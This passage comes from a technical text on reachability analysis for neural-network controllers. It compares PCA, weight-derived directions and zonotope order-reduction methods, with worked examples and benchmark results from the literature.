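Entesari and colleagues tested the tool on the double integrator, a standard control problem whose state is a position and a speed. Using four directions at each of five time steps gave 20 optimisation problems. These took 1.2 seconds in total for ε = 0.01 and 1.5 seconds for ε = 0.001, although the smaller tolerance required twice as many cuts. Training the network to have a smaller Lipschitz constant reduced the number of cuts at the smaller tolerance from 8,800 to 2,900. Like other methods that split the input set, the tool suits systems with few inputs.

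### When PCA chooses badly

PCA chooses directions that maximise variance, but the size of a box depends on the extreme points. *Bounds on the Quality of the PCA Bounding Boxes* (Dimitrov, Knauer and colleagues, 2009) shows that, for finite samples, there is no limit to how much larger the PCA box can be than the smallest box of any orientation, even in the plane.

A PCA box can be much larger than the set it encloses because its directions depend on how often each point is sampled. Suppose a rectangle 20 long and 1 high, centred at the origin, is sampled once at each corner and 4,000 times at each of the points (½, ½) and (−½, −½), which lie on its long sides. The repeated points dominate the covariance matrix and turn the first principal direction to about 42 degrees from the long sides. The PCA box then has an area of about 220, compared with 20 for the rectangle.

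Networks can easily produce uneven samples. If we choose inputs to the small network uniformly, a quarter of the outputs are exactly (0, 0), half lie on two edges of the triangle, and only a quarter lie in its interior. A controller that sends most states close to one target also produces uneven samples.

Much better guarantees hold if the points cover the convex hull of the set evenly. Dimitrov and colleagues proved these limits on the volume of the PCA box divided by that of the smallest box:

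| Dimension | Points fill | The ratio is never above | Examples come arbitrarily close to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | the hull's boundary | 2.737 | 2 |
| 2 | the whole hull | 2.104 | 2 |
| 3 | the whole hull | 7.807 | 4 |
| 4 | the whole hull | – | 16 |
| 8 | the whole hull | – | 4,096 |

The example in the plane is a diamond with corners near (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), stretched very slightly along one axis. PCA chooses the diagonals, which give a box of area about 4, while a box aligned with the diamond's sides has area about 2. In eight dimensions, a similar shape gives a PCA box whose sides are about 2.8 times as long as necessary, so its volume is about 4,096 times as large as necessary.

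The stretch is necessary because a regular diamond has the same variance in every direction, so PCA does not determine an orientation. When the variances are nearly equal, the orientation PCA returns depends largely on which samples happen to be drawn. For the small network with uniform inputs, the variance is 0.39 along y₁ and 0.50 along y₂, so PCA should return the coordinate axes. With 100 random samples, however, it is often off by more than 20 degrees.

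For this image, the error does little harm. A rectangle turned by an angle θ between 0 and 45 degrees needs an area of

4(1 + cos 2θ + sin 2θ)

to contain the triangle. This is 8 at both ends and reaches its maximum of about 9.7 at 22.5 degrees. The same argument that rules out zonotopes smaller than 8 rules out smaller rectangles, so rotation cannot improve on the axis-aligned box here.

Single distant points also influence PCA strongly, because covariance uses squared distances. A point twenty times as far from the mean as the others counts as much as 400 of them. This can help if the point marks a real extreme of the image. But if such points come from a part of the image that only some samples reach, the orientation will change from one run to the next.

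No choice of directions can make a box or polytope that encloses a curved image smaller than the image's convex hull. For the points (t, t²) with t between −1 and 1, the PCA box has area 2 and the convex hull has area 4/3.

### Directions from the weights

The verifier has the network's weights, so it can also calculate how each layer moves the sides of a set. Suppose one side of the input set lies on the line c·x = d, and the layer computes y = Wx + b with an invertible matrix W. Since x = W⁻¹(y − b), the condition c·x ≤ d becomes a bound on y in the direction cW⁻¹. If the verifier converts every side this way, the new polytope is exact.

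The double integrator shows the difference from PCA. Without control, each step adds the speed to the position and leaves the speed unchanged. If both start between −1 and 1, the square of states becomes a parallelogram with area 4. Its sides have outward normals ±(1, −1) and ±(0, 1), because the old position is the new position minus the speed. The axis-aligned box around it has area 8, the PCA box about 7.6 and the best possible rectangle 6. A PCA box can't match the parallelogram because PCA directions are always perpendicular.

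Entesari and Fazlyab extend this idea to whole ReLU networks, whose weight matrices are usually not square. They use the singular value decomposition, which writes W as a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. Each term multiplies the input's component along the unit vector vᵢ by σᵢ and places the result along the unit vector uᵢ. Reversing the terms with nonzero σᵢ gives the pseudoinverse W†, which replaces W⁻¹ in the formula.

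If a layer has more outputs than inputs, its image is flat. The method then adds two opposite directions for every uᵢ along which the output cannot vary, and the polytope is still exact as long as W has full rank. After each ReLU layer, the method adds one direction per neuron to require that its output is never negative. At the end, it removes near-duplicate directions, which are less than about 11 degrees apart.

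For the small network, the procedure finds the best possible directions:

1. The input square has sides in the directions ±(1, 0) and ±(0, 1).
2. The first weight matrix turns these into ±(1, 1) and ±(1, −1), up to length.
3. The ReLUs add (−1, 0) and (0, −1), for h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ 0.
4. The output weights turn the six directions into ±(1, 0), ±(0, 1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1).

The list contains (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the three directions that describe the triangle exactly. The last two come from the ReLUs, and PCA could not have found them along with (1, 0) because they are not perpendicular to it.

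When a layer has fewer outputs than inputs, the formula is only a heuristic. Take y₁ = x₁ + x₃ and y₂ = x₂ + x₃, with all inputs between −1 and 1. The image is a hexagon of area 12 whose sides face the directions ±(1, 0), ±(0, 1) and ±(1, −1). The pseudoinverse gives ±(2, −1), ±(−1, 2) and ±(1, 1), none of which matches a side of the hexagon. The resulting polytope has area 16, the same as an ordinary box, which needs only four directions instead of six.

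### Good directions need good bounds

So far the bounds in each direction have been exact. With looser bounds, the best directions may differ. The table gives the area of the enclosure of the small network's image for three sets of directions and three ways of computing the bounds.

| Directions | Exact bounds | Triangle relaxation | Zonotope with slope ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four coordinate directions | 8 | 12 | 16 |
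| The three sides of the exact image | 4 | 9 | 25 |
| The six directions from the weights | 4 | 8 | 15 |

The directions perpendicular to the triangle's three sides are ideal when the bounds are exact, but they are the worst choice when the bounds come from the slope-½ zonotope. The zonotope gives y₁ ≤ 3, y₂ − y₁ ≤ 2 and −y₂ − y₁ ≤ 2, which describe a triangle with corners (−2, 0), (3, 5) and (3, −5). This triangle has area 25, while the zonotope itself has area 14.

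A triangle has sharp corners, so moving its sides outward by a small amount moves the corners much further. Additional directions cut off these corners, even though they would add nothing if the bounds were exact. A verifier with loose bounds should therefore use more directions than the image has sides, or use the time to tighten the bounds.

Entesari and Fazlyab get better bounds by using DeepPoly to bound each direction and splitting the input box until the result is accurate enough. They also start every calculation from the initial box instead of the previous polytope, treating several time steps as one deeper network. They do this because bounding a network over a general polytope requires linear programs, and cutting such a polytope into pieces is awkward.

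They compared their method with ReachLipBnB and Everett and colleagues' Reach-LP, and each tool used its own directions. Reach-LP also splits the input set. Its greedy version uses simulations to decide where to split, while its uniform version splits evenly.

| System | Method | Optimisation problems | Total time (s) | Time per problem (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | ReachLipBnB | 24 | 2.45 | 0.102 |
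| | Reach-LP, greedy | 24 | 1.08 | 0.045 |
| | Reach-LP, uniform | 24 | 5.95 | 0.248 |
| | Directions from weights | 74 | 9.96 | 0.134 |
| Quadrotor, 6 state variables | ReachLipBnB | 192 | 2,170 | 11.3 |
| | Reach-LP, greedy | 144 | 18.8 | 0.13 |
| | Reach-LP, uniform | – | over 27 hours | – |
| | Directions from weights | 426 | 214 | 0.501 |

The new method solved about three times as many problems as the others on the double integrator, and two to three times as many on the quadrotor. It took 9 to 11 times as long as greedy Reach-LP. On the quadrotor it was still ten times as fast as ReachLipBnB, because DeepPoly with splitting needed far less time per problem than the Lipschitz bounds.

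The plots show clearly tighter sets for the double integrator, especially at later steps, and tight sets for the quadrotor after 12 steps. But Entesari and Fazlyab give no volumes, and their comparison changes several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the directions. For example, their method always starts from the initial box, so the excess at one step never enters the next. A tool that passes its enclosure forward would lack this advantage even with the same directions.

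### Combining several tilted boxes

A better test of the directions keeps the rest of the method the same. *Automatic Dynamic Parallelotope Bundles for Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* (Kim, Bak and Duggirala, 2021) reports such a test on systems without neural networks, where the next state is a polynomial function of the current one. The method encloses the states in a parallelotope bundle, which is an intersection of parallelotopes. A parallelotope is a box whose sides may lean, and in n dimensions it has n pairs of parallel sides.

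To move a bundle forward by one step, the tool bounds the next state in each new direction over every parallelotope of the current bundle. Every bound is valid because the bundle lies inside each parallelotope, so the tool keeps the tightest. Each parallelotope is an ordinary box in suitable coordinates, so the tool can use standard methods for bounding polynomials on boxes.

Kim and colleagues compared two automatic sources of directions with fixed diagonals. Both start from the support points, the points of the bundle that lie furthest in its current template directions. The tool computes where the system sends these points, and then does one or both of the following:

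- It fits a matrix A to the movement of the points by least squares and multiplies the old directions by A⁻¹. This is the rule for an invertible layer, applied to a linear approximation of the system.
- It runs PCA on the new positions of the points.

Using extreme points to choose the axes avoids some of the problems caused by uneven samples, because a cluster of points in the middle can't change the axes' directions. The tool can also keep directions from several earlier steps, which helps when the true set is curved.

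The table gives the total volume of the enclosures over all time steps. For each system, every strategy used the same number of parallelotopes, between two and five, plus an axis-aligned box. The last column gives the best result for any split between the two automatic sources.

| System | State variables | Fixed diagonals | PCA only | Linear fit only | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 2.86 | 1.51 | 0.228 | 0.189 |
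| Jet engine | 2 | 66,182 | 84,191 | 58,200 | 5,204 |
| Neuron | 2 | 202 | 83.9 | 154 | 73.1 |
| SIR epidemic model | 3 | 0.0209 | 0.117 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
| Two coupled oscillators | 4 | 3,023 | 388 | 5.52 | 5.25 |
| COVID model (in billionths) | 7 | 4.03 | 4.03 | 0.296 | 0.233 |

PCA alone was worse than the fixed diagonals on the jet engine and more than five times worse on the epidemic model. On the COVID model, the results for PCA and the fixed diagonals agree to nine digits. Every bundle also includes the axis-aligned box, so neither set of extra directions seems to have tightened the enclosure there. The linear fit beat PCA on every system except the neuron. The double integrator example suggests this is because a linear fit can follow a set whose sides aren't perpendicular, while PCA always returns a rectangle.

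Mixing the two sources gave the smallest volume on five of the six systems, and on the jet engine the mixture was 11 times as tight as the better source alone. But no single ratio worked best for every system. Kim and colleagues chose the best ratio for each system after seeing the results, so a user who has to choose in advance should expect a smaller gain.

The best splits reduced the volume by a factor of about 3 on the neuron, 13 to 17 on four other systems, and 576 on the coupled oscillators. The last figure has the weakest baseline, because no published set of diagonals existed for a four-variable system and the comparison used the best of several random selections instead. For systems with more than three variables, the volumes are also for an axis-aligned box around each bundle, not the bundle itself.

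A further test used random fixed directions, and the best automatic strategy gave smaller volumes on all the systems tested. Its advantage over fixed diagonals grew as the initial set became larger. It makes sense that the directions matter more for larger sets, because the wrapping effect can be greater.

### When samples also set the size

Some methods use data to choose both the orientation and the size of the box, so their guarantee is statistical. *PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) takes this approach for systems with unknown equations, where only simulated or recorded runs are available.

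One method trains small ReLU networks to predict the state at each time step from the starting state, and encloses their outputs with star sets. To account for prediction errors, it enlarges each enclosure by taking the Minkowski sum with a box that covers those errors. An earlier version centred this box at zero and aligned it with the coordinate axes. The new version centres it at the mean error and orients it by PCA.

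Conformal inference determines how large the box has to be. For each new run, the method measures the error along every PCA direction, divides it by the largest error seen in training in that direction, and keeps the largest of these ratios as the run's score. It sorts the scores of L new runs and takes the one with rank

⌈(L + 1)δ⌉

A new run from the same distribution has a score below this value with probability at least δ. With 20,000 runs and δ = 99.99%, the rank is 19,999, so the second-largest score sets the size of the box.

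These runs must be different from the ones used for PCA. Otherwise, the directions would fit the runs unusually well and the box would be too small for new runs. ReachLipBnB has no such restriction, because its samples never determine a bound.

The probability also depends on the distribution from which the starting states are drawn. The statistical set may always miss the outputs of certain inputs if those inputs are rare enough, whereas a certified enclosure contains the output for every input in the input set, including one that an attacker has chosen. If the real system differs from the simulator, the guarantee must allow for the difference. In one experiment, Hashemi and colleagues allowed for a 4% shift between the two distributions of scores. With 10,000 runs and δ = 95%, this raises the rank from 9,501 to 9,902.

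Even without a shift, 99.99% is an average over all possible calibration sets. When the second-largest of 20,000 scores is the threshold, the true share of future runs inside the enclosure falls below 99.99% for about 40% of calibration sets. A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee separates the chance in drawing the calibration set from the chance in future runs. Here it would state that, with 95% confidence over the draw of the calibration set, the enclosure contains at least 99.976% of future runs. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, prove that conformal prediction and two other common methods give closely related PAC bounds, but warn that the methods' guarantees differ subtly in meaning.

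Hashemi and colleagues study systems that include a quadcopter with 12 state variables and a powertrain with 27. Their simulations add Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, so no bounded set could contain every possible run, and statistical guarantees make sense. On the quadcopter, the new method gave visibly smaller sets than the earlier one at the same 99.99% level. Part of that improvement comes from using smaller networks, which made exact star sets practical to compute, and the experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of PCA.

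## Which directions survive when a zonotope is simplified?

Every unstable neuron adds a generator on each pass, so a controller with 100 unstable neurons would add 5,000 generators over the 50 passes of the cruise control benchmark. Order reduction keeps the number down but makes the set slightly larger. It requires choosing which generators to keep and which directions to use in place of the rest.

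The order of a zonotope is its number of generators divided by its dimension. A box has order 1, and the small network's output zonotope, with four generators in the plane, has order 2. An order limit of 20 allows 40 generators in the plane and 240 for a quadrotor with 12 state variables.

The number of generators grows much faster when the system's equations are unknown and the verifier works with a set of matrices that fit noisy data. Xie and Alanwar show in *Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) that if this set has γ generators, each step multiplies the number of generators by at least 1 + γ. For γ = 10, a single generator becomes at least 25.9 billion after ten steps.

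### Keeping some generators and boxing the rest

Girard's method, from 2005, is the most common. To reduce a zonotope in n dimensions to order ρ, it does the following:

1. It gives each generator a score, the sum of the absolute values of its entries minus the largest of them.
2. It keeps the (ρ − 1)n generators with the highest scores.
3. It encloses the others in an axis-aligned box. The box's half-width in each coordinate is the sum of the absolute values of their entries there, so n generators along the axes can replace them all.

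The method can score each generator separately because boxing several generators together gives the same result as boxing each one and adding the boxes. A generator parallel to an axis is its own box, so boxing it does not enlarge the set, and it scores zero whatever its length. The newest ReLU errors in a network are parallel to the axes until the next weight matrix changes their direction.

Combastel's method also boxes the surplus generators, but it keeps the generators with the greatest Euclidean length. Descriptions of the two methods are inconsistent. Xie and Alanwar, for example, use Euclidean length for Girard's method too.

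The choice of score affects how the small network's output zonotope is reduced. Its generators are (1, 0), (0, 1), (½, ½) and (½, −½), and its area is 14. Reducing it to three generators, or order 1.5, means keeping one and enclosing the other three in a box. Girard's method gives the generators scores of 0, 0, ½ and ½, so it keeps a diagonal one, say (½, ½). The other three become (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5), and the new area is 15. Combastel's method keeps (1, 0), which is longer than the diagonal generators, and replaces the rest with (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the result is a box with area 16.

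Reduction also discards dependence. The generators that Girard's method keeps still have their old factors, but the box's generators have new ones, so any link between the boxed part of the state and earlier quantities, such as the initial state, is lost.

### Boxing in other directions

The surplus generators can also be enclosed in a tilted box. The general method, described in *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes* (Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff, 2017), is to choose an invertible matrix A, multiply the generators by A⁻¹, enclose the result in an axis-aligned box, and multiply that box by A. The new generators then point along the columns of A, whereas in Girard's method they point along the coordinate axes.

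The PCA method uses the eigenvectors of GGᵀ, where the columns of G are the surplus generators. The generators and their negatives serve as the sample points, so the method needs no simulation and avoids the problem of uneven sampling.

Scott's method builds A from n generators that form a basis. It writes every surplus generator as a combination of these, then lengthens each basis vector enough to cover the surplus. Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, call this absorption. It adds no new generators, but the lengthened ones no longer have their old factors.

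Take a zonotope that stretches along a diagonal, with generators (3, 2), (2, 3), (1, 1) and (1, −1) and area 76. Reduce it to two generators, so that none survives unchanged:

- The coordinate box has half-widths 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 in both directions, so its area is 196.
- For PCA, GGᵀ has 15 in both diagonal entries and 12 in the other two. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 27 and 3. The half-widths along them are 12/√2 and 4/√2, which gives an area of 96.
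- For Scott's method, take (3, 2) and (2, 3) as the basis. Then (1, 1) is 0.2 times their sum, and (1, −1) is their difference. Each basis vector grows by a factor of 1 + 0.2 + 1 = 2.2, and the area is 96.8. With (3, 2) and (1, 1) as the basis, it would be 176.

The next table adds PCA and Scott's method for the network's zonotope. For this zonotope, PCA boxes the same three generators as Girard's method. Scott's method uses (1, 0) and (0, 1) as its basis and absorbs (½, −½).

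| Method | Area for the network's zonotope, 4 to 3 generators | Area for the diagonal zonotope, 4 to 2 generators |
|---|---|---|
| No reduction | 14 | 76 |
| Girard | 15 | 196 |
| Combastel | 16 | 196 |
| PCA | 18 | 96 |
| Scott | 15 | 96.8 |

PCA halves the area in one case and gives the worst result in the other. Xie and Alanwar prove that the PCA directions minimise an upper bound on the volume of the box, which is not the same as minimising the volume. One such bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For m surplus generators, it is

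volume ≤ 2ⁿ · m^(n/2) · √(s₁ ⋯ sₙ)

where sᵢ is the sum of the squares of the generators' components along the box's i-th direction. For the three generators boxed in the network's zonotope, turning from the coordinate axes to the PCA directions lowers this bound from 15 to 14.7. But it raises the actual area of the box from 9 to 12, because two of the three generators lie exactly along the axes.

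When the same zonotope is reduced to two generators, PCA can't determine the orientation of the enclosing box, because GGᵀ is 1.5 times the identity matrix. The box's area still ranges from 16 to 20, depending on the orientation.

### How the methods compare

Kopetzki and colleagues tested nine methods on random zonotopes, up to 100 for each combination of dimension and order, and reduced each zonotope to order 1. The generators pointed in random directions and had random lengths. Tightness is the n-th root of the volume ratio, which can be read as the average growth per dimension. The table gives the mean for six of the methods:

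| Method | 3 dimensions, order 2 | 3 dimensions, order 6 | 6 dimensions, order 2 | 6 dimensions, order 6 | Seconds for the last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate box | 1.65 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 1.67 | under 0.0005 |
| PCA | 1.37 | 1.28 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 0.001 |
| Clustering | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.90 | 2.47 | 0.18 |
| Search over some bases | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.49 | 0.87 |
| Search over all bases | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.45 | 556 |
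| Direct optimisation | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 3.4 |

The root makes the differences look small. A value of 2.11 in six dimensions corresponds to a volume about 88 times that of the original zonotope.

The two searches try sets of n generators as the columns of A and keep the set that gives the smallest volume. With 36 generators in six dimensions, there are 1.9 million such sets. Limiting the search to the 14 longest generators reduces this to 3,003 sets and makes the result only slightly looser. Direct optimisation starts from the PCA result and adjusts A numerically, so it can also use directions that match none of the generators. Clustering groups generators that point in similar directions, but its result is sometimes far too large. In one 15-dimensional case, it was 43 times as wide per dimension as the coordinate box.

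From about 20 dimensions, only PCA and the coordinate box were fast enough. The original zonotope's volume was too hard to compute in those dimensions, so Kopetzki and colleagues compared PCA with the box. In 60 dimensions, the PCA result was 7.6% smaller per dimension than the box at order 10 and 2.4% smaller at order 30, and took about 5 milliseconds. Compounded over 60 dimensions, the 7.6% reduction gives a volume less than 1% of the box's.

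The advantage shrinks as the order rises, falling in 15 dimensions from 7% at order 5 to 0.1% at order 300. A sum of many random generators is nearly round, and a round set needs the same size box in every orientation. This test probably understates the value of PCA, because the generators of a real system tend to line up as the dynamics repeatedly stretch the set in the same directions. Xie and Alanwar report volumes smaller by orders of magnitude than with Girard's method in the original coordinates, for similar numbers of generators. Their surplus generators share a structure because they all come from one model of noisy data.

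The method hardly matters in other problems. *Robust explicit model predictive control for hybrid linear systems with parameter uncertainties* (2023) compares seven methods on a pendulum that can hit a wall, and finds that they all give very similar volume errors. The paper conjectures that the geometry of the sets matters more than the method, and chooses a method for its numerical properties.

PCA is therefore worth trying when the surplus generators cluster around a few slanted directions, especially in high dimensions, where it is almost as fast as boxing. The coordinate method does as well or better when they lie mostly along the axes or point evenly in all directions. In low dimensions, a limited search or direct optimisation beats both if a second or so per reduction is acceptable. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) minimises an upper bound on the Hausdorff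 distance instead of volume. For nested sets, this distance is the furthest that any point of the larger set lies from the smaller one.

### Looking ahead to the next layer

The reduction that gives the smallest set at one layer does not always give the smallest set at a later layer. In the small network, the hidden zonotope has the generators (½, ½) for x₁, (½, −½) for x₂, and (½, 0) and (0, ½) for the ReLU errors. If the verifier reduces it to two generators before the last layer by boxing, the result is a square with side 3 and area 9, which the output weights map to a diamond with area 18. If it instead absorbs the two errors into the other two generators, they become (1, 1) and (1, −1). These give a diamond with area 8, which the output weights map to an axis-aligned square with area 16. The upper bound on y₁ is 4 after boxing and 3 after absorption, so only absorption proves that y₁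 ≤ 3.

Krsmanović and colleagues measure this effect for each generator g. If M is the matrix that the verifier will apply next, boxing g first costs

‖ |M| |g| ‖₁ − ‖ Mg ‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. This is how much boxing g now, instead of after the next step, adds to the total of the half-widths. In the small network, boxing the x₁ generator costs 1, while boxing a ReLU error costs nothing. The cost of absorbing g has the same form, with the basis vectors in place of the coordinate axes:

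‖ |MG*| |v| ‖₁ − ‖ Mg ‖₁

Here G* contains the basis vectors and v the coefficients of g in that basis. The RAZeR method absorbs the generators for which absorption enlarges the set less than boxing does, and boxes as many of the others as necessary. The result is sound for any M, so a poor prediction of the next step only makes the set larger.

RAZeR was tested on eleven nonlinear systems at orders 3, 5, 10 and 20, with the total width of the set measured at the final step. It almost always gave a tighter set than the best of Girard's, Combastel's, Scott's and the PCA method. Which of those four was best varied, and a user could not have known it in advance. The analysis took about 10% longer on average with RAZeR. RAZeR did worse on a few scenarios from two systems, probably because it predicted the next matrix inaccurately. The tests did not include neural networks, but prediction should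 be easier for them because the next weight matrix is known exactly during verification.

*Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026) describes a controller that looks several steps ahead, rather than one as RAZeR does, and chooses the sequence of methods with the smallest predicted error. Switching methods is safe because each reduction is sound. Krsmanović and colleagues adapted this controller to their benchmarks and found that it tended to choose Scott's method while the basis vectors were close to perpendicular. Repeated steps gradually skewed the basis, so absorbing generators enlarged the zonotope more, until the controller switched to a boxing method, which restored perpendicular directions. RAZeR matched or beat the controller in many scenarios and was 5 times as fast as its quickest version and 100 times as fast as its slowest.

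There is no next matrix after the last step, so Krsmanović and colleagues suggest using the directions of the safety property instead, so that the excess falls where it affects the proof least.

### Reducing a polynomial zonotope

A polynomial zonotope has more to lose, because its shape depends on products of shared factors. Kochdumper and Althoff reduce it as follows:

1. They select the shortest generators, dependent and independent together.
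2. They replace each product of factors in the selected dependent generators with a new independent factor. If all the exponents are even, the product lies between 0 and 1, so half of the generator goes into the centre and the other half gets the new factor.
3. They reduce the resulting ordinary zonotope to order 1 and add it back as independent generators.

The second step removes both the curvature of those terms and their link to the rest of the set. In one of Kochdumper and Althoff's examples, a time step leads to the set 0.368α + 0.632α², which ranges from −0.054 to 1. Replacing α² with ½ + ½β lowers the lower bound to −0.368, because α and β can now both be −1.

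In the fan-shaped example of the earlier section,

(4, 4) + α₁(2, 0) + α₂(1, 2) + α₁³α₂(2, 2) + β₁(1, 0)

the two shortest generators are (1, 0) and (2, 0). Boxing them together gives one independent generator, (3, 0). At the bottom of the fan, where the second coordinate is 0, the first coordinate originally ran from 2 to 4. After the reduction it runs from −2 to 4, because the sideways shift no longer depends on α₁. The new set is also symmetric about (4, 4), so it is no longer a fan.

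Every reduction moves some of the set from the dependent generators to the independent ones. This makes later steps less accurate, since a quadratic map keeps exact products only for dependent factors. When the independent part becomes too large relative to the dependent part, Kochdumper and Althoff restructure the set by reducing the independent generators to n and giving each a new dependent factor. Later quadratic maps can then keep exact products of the new factors, but restructuring does not recover the lost dependence. It also enlarges the set each time, so doing it too often is harmful.

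They use Girard's method for ordinary reduction and combine it with PCA for restructuring, with a default order of 50. PCA probably justifies its extra computation in restructuring, because the n directions chosen there shape all later polynomial terms. Xie and Alanwar's Chebyshev verifier limits the size of the set by capping the degree of the dependent terms and the number of independent generators.

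### Can reduction make an enclosure diverge?

When an enclosure grows out of control, order reduction may be the cause. Fingerhut and colleagues tested this possibility while comparing their mixed-monotone networks, trained to have tight bounds, with zonotopes on ordinary networks. Each network predicted the next state of a system of two connected water tanks, and the verifier applied the network repeatedly. After every time step, the verifier reduced the zonotope to order 20 with Girard's method.

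For ordinary networks with eight layers, the median size of the zonotope passed one million after 11 steps, although the sampled states were converging. Fingerhut and colleagues then repeated the test on the tanks and on a pendulum with orders of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200. Raising the order from 20 to 200 made the zonotope about ten times smaller after 20 steps, with little change beyond order 100. But it did not change the median step at which the zonotope first became more than 100 times as large as the sampled set in either system.

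Reduction therefore made the enclosures larger but did not cause them to diverge. The divergence more likely comes from the relaxation error that the eight layers add at every step. When this pattern appears, it makes sense to tighten the relaxations or split the input set before allowing more generators.

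## How do the shapes compare in a control loop?

The water-tank enclosures diverged because each step's error carried over into the next. A control loop has the same problem, and the verifier must also combine the controller's commands with the states that produced them.

### One control cycle

A digital controller reads the state at fixed times and holds its command constant until the next reading. In each cycle, the verifier encloses the commands for the current states, adds them to the set as extra coordinates, and keeps them constant while it advances the set to the next control instant. It then removes these coordinates. A safety property must also hold between control instants, so the verifier encloses the states in between as well. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the verifier must show that the whole enclosure lies inside the goal at the required time.

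Many tools use one shape for the network and another for the plant, the system that the network controls. Each conversion between the two shapes can lose dependence.

### Why states and commands should share factors

Suppose a state x changes at the rate u, and once per unit of time the controller sets u = −0.5x. The next state is x − 0.5x = 0.5x, so the range of x halves in every cycle. If x starts between −1 and 1, then u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A verifier that stores only these two ranges has to allow x = 1 together with u = 0.5, although this pair never occurs, so its bound on the next state is 1.5 instead of 0.5.

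| Cycles | True bound on x | Bound with x and u independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 50 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | 640 million |

Running the controller more often doesn't help. With a period of 0.1, the true range shrinks by 5% per cycle while the computed range grows by 5%. After ten units of time, the bound is 0.006 for the true range and 132 for the computed range.

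With a shared factor, x = α and u = −0.5α, so the verifier gets x + u = 0.5α, which is exact.

A real controller is nonlinear, so its enclosure also has an error term. For a smooth controller, the error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the set's width. Suppose that for states between −r and r the command is −0.5x with an error of up to 0.25r². The next radius is then

0.5r + 0.25r²

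This is smaller than r if r is below 2 and larger if r is above 2. Starting from 1.9, the radius falls to 0.28 after ten cycles, but starting from 2.1 it grows to 188. Closed-loop proofs often succeed or fail abruptly in this way, which is why splitting the initial set can make a failed proof succeed.

Xie and Alanwar observed such a collapse on the oscillator with gated damping, starting from an initial set for which only their Chebyshev version completed the run. The Taylor enclosure was 2.7 times as large as the Chebyshev one at step 17, 7.8 times at step 20 and 30 times at step 21, and it overflowed at step 22.

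Polynomial zonotopes can share factors in a direct way. Kochdumper and colleagues stack the generators of the states on top of those of the commands wherever the factors are the same. For example, take

x = 2 + α + ½α²

u = −1 − ½α − ¼α² + 0.1β

The joint set has centre (2, −1) and generators (1, −½) for α, (½, −¼) for α² and (0, 0.1) for β. The sum x + u is 1 + ½α + ¼α² + 0.1β, which ranges from 0.65 to 1.85. The general formula for joining two polynomial zonotopes would give u its own copy of α, so the α terms in x and u could no longer cancel.

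The same idea works with other shapes. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) describes every element of the loop with linear expressions in shared symbols, and extends this to polynomial expressions. CROWN-Reach bounds the network's output between linear functions of its input and combines these symbolically with the Taylor models of the plant.

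### Passing between Taylor models and zonotopes

JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. The simplest way to connect them is to enclose the set in a box at every switch between the two, but this discards all dependence between coordinates and brings back the wrapping effect. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, found a way to keep much of the dependence.

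They use structured zonotopes, which have two generators per dimension. In n dimensions, n generators may point anywhere and the other n lie along the axes. Their example starts from the Taylor model

y₁ = 1.7 − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.6x₁²

y₂ = 1.2 + 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 0.6x₂²

with both variables between −1 and 1. The linear terms become the generators (−0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.8). Each square lies between 0 and 1, so 0.6x₁² and 0.6x₂² are both 0.3 ± 0.3. The midpoints move the centre to (2, 1.5), and the half-widths become the generators (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3). A remainder would simply lengthen these last two.

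Converting the zonotope back to a Taylor model is exact. The first two generators become the linear terms, and the two along the axes become the remainder. But the conversion to a zonotope has already removed the curvature, so a verifier that converted the states back in every cycle would lose curvature each time.

Schilling and colleagues therefore keep the original Taylor model of the states, with its curved terms, and send a zonotope enclosure of it through the network. They reduce the output to a structured zonotope with Girard's method, convert only that to a Taylor model, and attach it to the original.

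This preserves the dependence between state variables and some of the dependence between commands. It appears to lose the link between a state and its own command, because the published algorithm gives the commands new variables. In the x − 0.5x example, the next bound would still be 1.5. Kochdumper and colleagues, including Schilling, also say that JuliaReach's weakness is the dependence it loses when converting to zonotopes.

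Even so, JuliaReach was the first tool to analyse every benchmark of the 2021 competition. In one of them, a unicycle has to reach its goal within 10 seconds and does so only at the last moment. Without splitting the initial set, the enclosure met the requirement for three of the four state variables and narrowly missed it for the fourth. Splitting the set into 24 pieces made the proof succeed, in 93 seconds.

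Sherlock, which approximates the whole controller by a polynomial, needed no splitting but took 526 seconds, partly because it repeats the analysis for each controller output. NNV, which passes sets between separate methods for the network and the plant, ran out of memory.

Sherlock took 30 seconds on TORA, the cart steadied by a rotating mass, while JuliaReach took 2,040. The zonotopes were loose for that controller, so JuliaReach had to split heavily. Sherlock's enclosures diverged on a double pendulum and an airplane, whose controllers have two and six outputs, while JuliaReach took 4 and 29 seconds. Schilling and colleagues had to add a ReLU to the controller's output layer in four of the six problems, including these two, to suit Sherlock. On those four, they compared enclosures and run times, but not proofs of the original properties.

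### Polynomial zonotopes around the whole loop

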